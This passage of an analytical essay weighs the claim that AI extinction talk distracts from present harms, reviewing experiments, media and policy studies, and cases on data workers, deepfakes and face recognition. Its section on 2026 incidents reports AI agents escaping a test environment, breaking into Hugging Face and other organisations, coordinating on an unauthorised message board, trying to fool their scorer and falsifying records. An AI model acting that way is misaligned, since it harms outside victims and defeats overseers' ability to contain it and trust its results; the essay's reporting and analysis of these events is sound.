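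The clearest record of this group widening is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. According to a British government notice from July 2025, the report's expert advisory panel consists of nominees from the 30 nations invited to that summit, plus the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Brazil nominated a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo, and Chile also nominated an academic. The countries invited included China, India and Indonesia, as well as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, three of Africa's 54 states. The panel is far more varied by nationality than the respondents to any survey of effective altruists.

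Outside reviewers have also become more varied. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) thanked 33 organisations from civil society and industry, including two African ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* thanked 48, at least five of them African, including the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi and the Equiano Institute. Two Indian organisations, NASSCOM and Digital Futures Lab, joined the list. But Zhipu, the only Chinese company on the 2025 list, and the South African company Lelapa AI were not on the 2026 list.

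The panel's members advise the chair on the content, and reviewers comment on a text that others have drafted. The secretariat for the 2025 edition came from the British government's AI Safety Institute and from Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec. A good objection from Nairobi may still get a bad paragraph removed, but it comes after someone has decided what the report is about.

The MATS fellowship's applicant pool is changing faster than its mentor pool is likely to, and fellows work on problems that mentors have offered to supervise. If today's fellows stay, some will choose the problems themselves within a few years. New groups in Africa and Latin America have less reason to expect to choose their own problems, because they depend on grants and the largest grant-maker is still a foundation in California.

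## Experiments on whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics think that when foundations spend money on preventing catastrophe, less goes to work on present harms. Alex Hanna, research director at Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender set out this distraction hypothesis in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that corporate labs justify their warnings with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", while AI is already contributing to wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography.

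The journal Nature took a similar position in a June 2023 editorial, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price and Connelly, *Nature and the Machines*, 2023). As summarised in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a few executives and technologists dominate the debate. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that companies were in effect saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour (remarks reproduced in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that catastrophe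 stories also obscure strained power grids and invasive surveillance.

Extinction talk could distract several groups from present harms. Readers might care less about biased software after reading about extinction, editors might drop stories about bias, donors might stop funding work on it, or legislators might never address it. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, the public could stay worried about bias while a parliament spent its only debate on AI discussing rogue machines.

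### Three experiments on readers

The effect on readers is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose a favorable comparison after seeing the results.

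One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. P is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and some differences will look convincing by chance, so they also calculated a stricter, adjusted P.

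| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
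| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The ratings rose in six of the seven estimates, although only one rise is clearly more than chance.

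The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in how significant participants in Study 2 thought the impact of present harms would be. Its adjusted P of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is too small a difference to justify dismissing the result. The better reason to doubt it is that Study 3, a larger experiment, found a small rise. The margin of error for that estimate, calculated from the unadjusted P, is about 0.3 points either way, so it is compatible with a slight fall but not with one of 0.42. Only Study 2 included British participants, but a different reaction among them is unlikely to explain the whole drop. They made up half the sample, so their ratings would have had to fall by about 0.84 points, far more than any other change in the table.

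In Study 3, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they had extinction in mind, since nothing could have a larger impact. Perhaps many people were reporting a general sense that AI is serious. If so, the ratings are not very sensitive to a shift in priorities.

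### What a rating leaves out

A participant can rate catastrophe higher without rating any other risk lower, but a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose. Every member could sincerely rate both catastrophe and biased hiring software nine out of ten, and the committee could still pass the bill on catastrophe and leave the one on hiring software until next year. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks and gave them a petition to sign, which both come closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

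The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, read once. People who have seen such headlines every week for three years might react differently, either because they have grown more afraid or because they have stopped noticing. A comparison with a control group that reads nothing also can't show what happens when an editor prints a story about extinction instead of one about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes, roughly correctly, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

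### In the newspapers

Coverage of both present harms and extinction grew after 2022. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), researchers in Sweden had coders sort articles about AI by the kind of risk they discussed. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, articles about short-term risks increased sharply and those about long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles made no argument about risk.

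Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative impacts from 16,312 articles. Of the six kinds of risk they distinguished, societal risks came up most often, existential risks ranked fifth and environmental risks ranked last. The low ranking of environmental risks supports critics who say the industry's use of energy and water gets too little coverage. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from retrieving about three-quarters of the articles they had identified.

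These counts rule out the crudest version of the hypothesis, in which extinction stories displace all other stories. They can't rule out a milder version, in which stories about present harms might have increased even faster without the extinction statement of May 2023, because there is no Swedish coverage unaffected by the statement to compare against.

### Searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their trend data from an analysis posted to an effective altruist forum in late 2023. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp than the ethics camp, calls each strand of the evidence weak on its own. One strand is Google searches for 14 terms: four subjects (such as algorithmic bias and copyright), five prominent critics, and five organisations. The author estimated how searches for each term changed with searches about existential risk, controlling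 for general interest in AI. For ten of the terms, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. As searches about existential risk rose, searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, also rose, while searches for copyright fell and searches for "AI ethics" fell slightly.

The model assumes that nothing else drove both sets of searches, which the author admits is false. For example, Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike over AI that year, which must have affected searches for copyright. The raw figures support the defenders a little more, since searches for both copyright and "AI ethics" were higher after the spring of 2023 than just before it.

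Grants to the critics' own organisations grew too. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

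However, foundations take months to approve a grant, so the awards of August 2023 may reflect decisions made before extinction was in the news. The analysis also ends that December, only about eight months after the alleged distraction began, and covers organisations that were already well known. If money did move, the group that lost out might be a small one in Nairobi or São Paulo that never got its first grant and so would not appear on any list of awards.

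### Which warnings move people

Some campaigners against catastrophic risk have concluded that talk of extinction does not mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Unlike ratings, this method prevents people from scoring every message highly.

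Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, though the youngest adults ranked them fourth of the six themes. Messages about inequality, which the critics care about much more, also did poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

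A message that persuades so few people probably doesn't draw the public away from other causes. But the test did not cover ministers, officials and donors, who may respond to a letter from famous scientists even if voters don't. Campaigners who take the advice will spend their money publicising lost jobs and harm to children, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Critics may not welcome this, because Trippenbach and colleagues want public anger about everyday harms to create demand for measures against AI risks that include extinction. Someone who has lost her job to software might prefer a campaign whose main purpose is to help her.

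### Laws and political agendas

Hanna and Bender care most about the effect on law, which is also the hardest to measure. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, claim that the catastrophe narrative is already shaping policy and "creating political lock-in effects". They don't explain how the lock-in works, but one plausible mechanism is that a government frightened by talk of extinction sets up an office to study the risk and hires people who know about it. When later ministers ask that office for advice on AI, its staff might then focus on the dangers they were hired to study.

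The examples Bareis and colleagues give are uneven. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later Bengio, who fears extinction, was chosen to chair a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gave him real influence over a set of rules. But the EU's AI Act, which the code supplements, deals at length with AI in hiring, credit and policing. Bareis and colleagues also cite the influence of Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel on the American vice-president, J. D. Vance. Andreessen, however, wants AI to advance faster, so his access to the White House is weak evidence of success for people who fear AI.

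They also cite California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft and which would have required safety tests for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He feared it would burden the state's companies, and he objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. But Newsom also signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, so SB 1047 had not distracted him from present harms.

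Bareis and colleagues argue more generally that attention is limited, so any attention given to one possible future must be taken from something else. This is true if total attention is fixed, but it need not be taken from AI's present harms. A newspaper may make room for stories about extinction by cutting its coverage of cryptocurrency, and a parliament alarmed about AI may spend more time on AI overall.

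For their main study, Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed who owns the data centres and chips that an uncontrollable AI would need, or what political conditions would let anyone build it. A minister who read only these papers about AI would therefore learn very little about corporate power. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical work tends to appear in journals outside the two databases they searched.

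The most systematic evidence about law comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which examined 684 proposed and enacted federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model scored how thoroughly each document covered 24 risks. System security, robustness and governance failures got the most attention, and most socioeconomic and environmental risks got much less. Finance and health care, where software can decide who gets a loan or a treatment, received less coverage than national security, although a panel of 272 experts considered both highly vulnerable.

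Critics can fairly say that the federal government neglects several of their subjects, but Hung and colleagues don't establish whether talk of extinction is to blame, because they describe where attention went without explaining why. Security and robustness concern anyone who runs a computer system, and the documents rarely mention the dangers of many AI agents interacting, which worry many safety researchers. The count also omits general laws against discrimination, which apply to AI. Someone could look for distraction by using the same documents to compare the share devoted to socioeconomic risks before and after the spring of 2023.

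Britain's November 2023 summit is the clearest case of an agenda tilted towards catastrophe. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by likening the event to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. The comparison is reasonable for a biased algorithm used by one city's police, but much less so for the workers in Kenya or the Philippines who label data for American companies, because no single government can set the terms of that work.

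### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the logic of the distraction argument, which critics usually leave implicit. They reconstruct it with two premises, the first being that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

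They accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. Executives dominated debates about tobacco and energy without predicting human extinction, usually by playing down risks. Companies respond to present harms when their brands suffer, as when Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians have also continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous models.

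These replies show that critics have not proved their case, but they do not show that the critics are wrong. Much of the evidence consists of single examples, and a critic could collect others. The point about ChatGPT is a rival explanation that nobody has tested against the critics' own. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Still, anyone who makes a causal claim ought to supply evidence for it, and Swoboda and colleagues are right that critics have mostly just asserted theirs.

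They are also right to question the second premise, because the two concerns often support each other. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, people who read about extinction came away thinking AI was more capable of causing present harms too. Price and Connelly point out that if addictive software damages people's mental health, societies will cope less well with every other threat. The safety researchers Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that taking doomsday seriously is no reason to stop discussing present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts money and legislative attention, yet she welcomed Biden's order as quite comprehensive. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking claims about AI, has said publicly that he was wrong about distraction. He thinks the safety and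 ethics camps have repeatedly benefited from each other's lobbying since that order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

The same decision can also set back both camps. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he ended its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous models.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs remain. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove racist material from training data, but someone worried about AI deceiving its makers may think this won't help with deception. Much depends on how legislators draft a rule. A law that requires every developer to test its systems and report problems can address both concerns. A law that covers only the few largest models, as SB 1047 would have, won't reach the small, freely downloadable ones that people use to make deepfakes of women they know.

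## Case reports of harm already done

Critics who call extinction talk a distraction usually contrast hypothetical harm with real harm. They cite lawsuits, interviews, audits and leaked accounts as evidence of real harm, and these sources vary a good deal in what they can establish.

### Data workers in Kenya

OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT safer for users with a filter that recognises violent and abusive text, which required people to read and label such text. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, recount how the company hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Nairobi. Sama's employees worked nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. Time magazine, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said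 also had to cover its other costs. Several workers said the job had left them mentally scarred.

Muldoon and Wu compare Sama's pay with a receptionist's minimum wage in Nairobi, $1.52 an hour, while Sama says it has paid four times the local minimum. Both claims could be true, because Kenya sets different minimum wages for different occupations and places.

The main court case concerns Facebook moderators, whom Sama employed to remove violent and sexual posts. Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and a larger group followed in 2023. Their allegations include human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union busting (allAfrica, 2026). They are seeking $1.6 billion, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Meta replies that Sama did the hiring and firing, and that Meta requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard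 and provide trained support on site. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In April 2026 allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 moderators, but the order it described only required a Meta director to appear for cross-examination.

The moderators' best medical evidence is a report filed in December 2024, in which a Nairobi psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. The report shows that many people who did this work are ill, but not how common the disorder is among moderators, because everyone diagnosed was suing and there was no comparison group of people in other jobs. The work can evidently injure people in a rich country too. Moderators in the United States made the same complaint, and Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay them $52 million, less than two years after the first of them sued, while the Kenyans have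 waited more than four years without a verdict.

Other researchers have studied workers beyond the plaintiffs. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* draws on evidence from 116 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, some of them subcontracted by Meta, ByteDance or OpenAI. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator says her employer repeatedly put her "on the bench", leaving her for months without a stable income. Scale AI, a large American data-labelling company, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing material, lets them stop a task at any time and pays at least the local minimum wage.

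Some of the workers now do research themselves. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025). Standpoint theorists would see this as more than testimony, since the workers are investigating their situation together. They know the contracts and the working day better than outside researchers could. They also have a stake in the result, as Sama and Meta do.

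In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a large contract. Swedish newspapers had reported in February that Kenyan staff labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses could see people undressing. According to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*, some employees blamed the layoffs on colleagues who had talked to reporters, although Sama's management never linked the layoffs to the reports. Workers who want safer jobs gain nothing if the company leaves. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, is therefore demanding tighter regulation of the whole outsourcing industry, along with compensation and investigations (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

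### Deepfake models of women

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their makers on Civitai, a website where people share image generators. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers also read the names and descriptions of a different sample, 15,349 variants of two popular image generators on Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face, and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict an identifiable person. Of those people, 2,008 (96%) appeared to be women.

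Hawkins and colleagues can say less about how many of the models people use to make sexual images, because for ethical reasons they generated none. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude". About 12% of the 2,083 models were openly sexual, usually because the woman depicted worked in pornography. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid labeling their models as sexual. The study counts models and shows whom they target, but it doesn't count victims. Some targets were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Makers needed as few as 20 photographs to train a model.

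On 27 May 2025, about three weeks after the study appeared, Civitai committed to removing all models that depict real people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). Copies already downloaded still work, but the study's count of models is now a poor guide to what is available on the site. Deselaers and Heard cited the count in Daily Maverick in November 2026 without mentioning the change. They also cited a UN Women survey in which nearly one in four of the women journalists, activists and human rights defenders surveyed had faced abuse involving AI. The survey is better evidence of harm because it measures how many people have faced abuse, rather than how many models were available.

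Civitai acted while payment processors were pressuring it, which supports Deselaers and Heard's view that regulators should target the money. Deselaers and Heard also doubt that slowing AI down would help, but Hawkins and colleagues' data fit less well with that view. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better image generator. By December, 44% of the small add-ons for Flux on Civitai depicted real people. A more capable model apparently made the abuse easier, though a pause limited to the largest language models would not have delayed Flux.

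### Face recognition and target selection

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested how accurately commercial software from three companies classified faces as male or female. They ran 2017 versions of the software on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in Africa and Europe. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies soon released better versions, and a retest in 2019 found much smaller gaps.

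Later audits have found similar bias in other systems. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police use to search custody photographs, and the Home Office disclosed the results in December 2025. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women). The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold for a match to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads. Officers are supposed to check every match, so a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion without leading to a wrongful arrest.

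The gravest case is also the hardest to verify. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war in Gaza the army used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and accepted that about 10% of its judgments were errors. If that rate applied to the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said that they might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man, and that commanders at times allowed 15 or 20 civilians to be killed in order to kill one junior militant. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot inspect the software, so the figures depend on the officers'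 word.

According to the officers, people remained in control of the software. They chose the acceptable error rate and number of dead bystanders, and the software let them apply those choices thousands of times. A safety framework concerned only with loss of human control would not address this harm.

### The colonial matrix

Muldoon and Wu offer a way to connect cases as different as a labour dispute in Nairobi and a website full of deepfakes. They use Quijano's "colonial matrix of power", which describes how colonial domination outlasted the empires in four areas of life. They concentrate on two of these, the economy and knowledge, and the table extends their scheme to all four.

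| Area of control | Case | What the evidence documents | What the theory adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Data work in Kenya | American companies buy distressing work at low wages through a contractor | The division of labour continues a colonial one |
| Knowledge | Face recognition | Error rates differ by race and sex | Western categories pass for universal ones |
| Gender and sexuality | Deepfakes | Nearly all the labelled models depict women | Control of women's bodies belongs to the same system |
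| Authority, including armies | Target selection in Gaza | Officers describe automated marking, which the army disputes | The software extends colonial rule |

Contracts, payslips and test results support the third column. The claims in the last column are interpretations, and the one about labour can be disputed, because companies look for cheap workers and might find a poor country that was never colonised just as attractive. Even if wages explain why the jobs moved abroad, empire helps to explain where they went, because it spread the languages that companies need. American companies can hire English-speaking data workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines because Britain and the United States ruled those countries, and French companies send similar work to Madagascar, a former French colony.

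The other links to colonial rule are looser. Most deepfakes in the Oxford study depict actresses, musicians and other public figures, many of them rich and Western. Sexism explains this targeting better than colonial rule does. Muldoon and Wu themselves warn against treating everything Western as oppressive, and they point out that China has suffered from European power and also pursued its own expansion.

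If decolonial critics are right about the labour market, reforming one contractor will achieve little, because the buyer can hire another. Some evidence supports this prediction. Moderators in Ghana have taken legal action against Meta over complaints like those in Kenya. But moderators in Spain, a former imperial power, have done so too, so legal action of this kind is not confined to former colonies. The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to empires, and that interpretation should likewise be kept separate from the events she reports.

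### AI agents break into real organizations

Until 2026, critics of existential-risk framings could say that the harms they described had already happened, while those the other side feared had not. In July of that year, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI accepted METR's count, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face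 in hacking incident* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. It found the incidents by searching its records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

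People who fear loss of control were most struck by how the agents behaved after they escaped. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who helped METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack, explains that the agents already had a way to get the answers to their test and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra had assumed they were trying to steal the answers. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of success to help the group, and some experimented with falsifying the record of what they had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the incident to recognised signs of loss of control, such as acquiring resources without permission.

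The incident roughly fits Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot. Nobody had to give the agents a desire for power, because access to other computers was useful for their task. Cotra goes further, saying the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. That is a personal impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance. She also grants that the agents made little effort to hide from people.

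Critics said the test was badly run. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, says that basic engineering practice would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomous machines lets the company escape blame while advertising its product. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Gebru had expected someone to go to prison, and complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* thought the attack was noisy and old-fashioned, and said that someone should have stopped it.

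The charge of negligence looks well founded, because OpenAI took days to notice that its own agents were attacking another company. But negligence explains how the agents got out better than it explains why hundreds of them, which were supposed to be isolated, cooperated to deceive the scorer. Khlaaf objects to attributing intent to software, but the fear of losing control doesn't depend on intent, because a program that reliably deceives its evaluators is a problem even if it doesn't mean to.

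The likelihood of a catastrophe depends partly on how carefully companies handle dangerous systems, and Khlaaf's account suggests that they are careless. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container. He said people would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemical, a view Gebru could share.

The dispute may stay unsettled because investigators lack access. Redwood Research says its agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigators therefore did not examine whether ordinary precautions would have been enough. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has now documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped tests or faked results, and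 wants outside experts to investigate the worst.

### "No empirical warrant"

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues that claims of extinction risk from AI lack "empirical warrant" and distract people from surveillance and concentrated power. For AI to cause extinction, he says, a machine must keep improving itself without human help, form its own strategies, and have lethal goals that nobody can correct. He found no instance of any of these in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion".

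Some of his evidence is weak. He shows that annual gains on a well-known test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold. But gains on any test must shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%.

He is right that an absence of evidence should lower confidence, but by how much depends on whether the evidence should have appeared by now. Suppose someone put the chance that the extinction argument is correct at 10%, and thought that, if it were, there was an 80% chance of seeing no sign of trouble by 2025. If it were wrong, there would certainly be no sign. After a quiet sixty years, the estimate should fall to

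(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8.2%.

Most of those years tell us little, because no computer of the time could have done what the argument describes.

The 2026 incidents affect some of El Louadi's links more than others. In a table of risks, he had entered "None observed" for misalignment, and he had cited chatbots' flattery of users as a sign that they were too deferential to pursue goals of their own. Agents that conspire to cheat are hard to call deferential, so that part of his case is out of date. But the agents did not improve themselves or kill anyone, and their misbehaviour may well be correctable. He had also acknowledged that data ending in 2025 could not rule out later acceleration, and had asked for concrete evidence of the necessary abilities and failures. The incidents provide some evidence of the failures.

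His table also shows how hard it is to separate real from hypothetical harm. Under "observable" risks it lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a projection, not a count of people who have lost work. By contrast, the break-in at Hugging Face harmed a known victim.

### From cases to comparisons

Critics claim that AI's harms exist and that they fall unequally, but only some of these reports can test the second claim. Hawkins and colleagues counted models of both men and women, and the National Physical Laboratory compared error rates across groups, so either could have found no disparity. Interviews with data workers in Nairobi can't show whether workers in Texas are treated just as badly. The American settlement allows a better comparison, and it suggests that the inequality lies at least partly in how quickly people get redress.

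No collection of cases can establish whether present harms are larger than the danger of extinction, because the comparison depends on the probability of extinction, which the cases don't measure. Someone who accepts every report from Kenya and Gaza could still put that probability at 1% or at one in a million, and the expected deaths would differ by a factor of ten thousand. The agents' break-ins are a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but they don't show where between those two figures it should fall.

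Case reports are more useful than existential-risk scenarios for deciding whom to hold responsible. The moderators can name the companies that gave them the work, and the police can identify the setting that produced the false matches. Nobody needs to estimate the chance of human extinction before changing that setting.

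## Who would suffer most in a catastrophe

Several of these cases show AI harming people who were already disadvantaged, and many writers expect a catastrophe to follow the same pattern. They argue that a disaster short of extinction would do the most damage where hospitals, governments and household savings are weakest. Singh and Vale use this argument against the existential-risk framing, while some safety advocates use it to persuade poorer countries that advanced AI is their problem too.

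Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the advocates' case in the most detail in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They expect AI that equals or outperforms people at economically valuable tasks to do the most damage in countries with weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies built on cheap labour. They point to Myanmar, where the share of people with internet access rose from under 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. The internet brought information and work, but people also used the new platforms to spread hate speech that worsened ethnic violence.

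Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers. Five of them (poverty, war, dictatorship, manipulation and the loss of local cultures) could plausibly be worse in the Global South. The sixth is that AI might act against human values, possibly to the point of causing human extinction, which would kill everyone regardless of where they live.

*Will AI resilience protect developing nations* applies the argument to the release of powerful models. Some people accept the risks of release because they expect society to adapt, but most developing countries lack the institutions to adapt by 2030. Preparedness in the countries that build AI therefore does not justify careless releases. Preparedness is uncertain even in those countries, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that most measures to make societies more resilient work against AI harms.

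### Deaths in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured recent global disaster. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues estimated in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) that 14.83 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years. Governments had reported only 5.42 million deaths from the disease.

The first column below comes from *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, the Pan American Health Organization's summary of the same project. The last column comes from *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review that pooled estimates for 79 countries.

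| Countries by income | Share of excess deaths | Rough share of world population | Pooled excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 16% | 76 |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 32% | 150 |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 43% | 133 |
| Low | 4% | 9% | not given |

The first two columns suggest that rich countries suffered about their proportionate share of deaths, but the pooled rates suggest that middle-income countries did nearly twice as badly as rich ones. The columns differ partly because the review weights small countries almost as heavily as large ones, and because China, which had few excess deaths in those years, lowers the upper-middle-income share in the first column.

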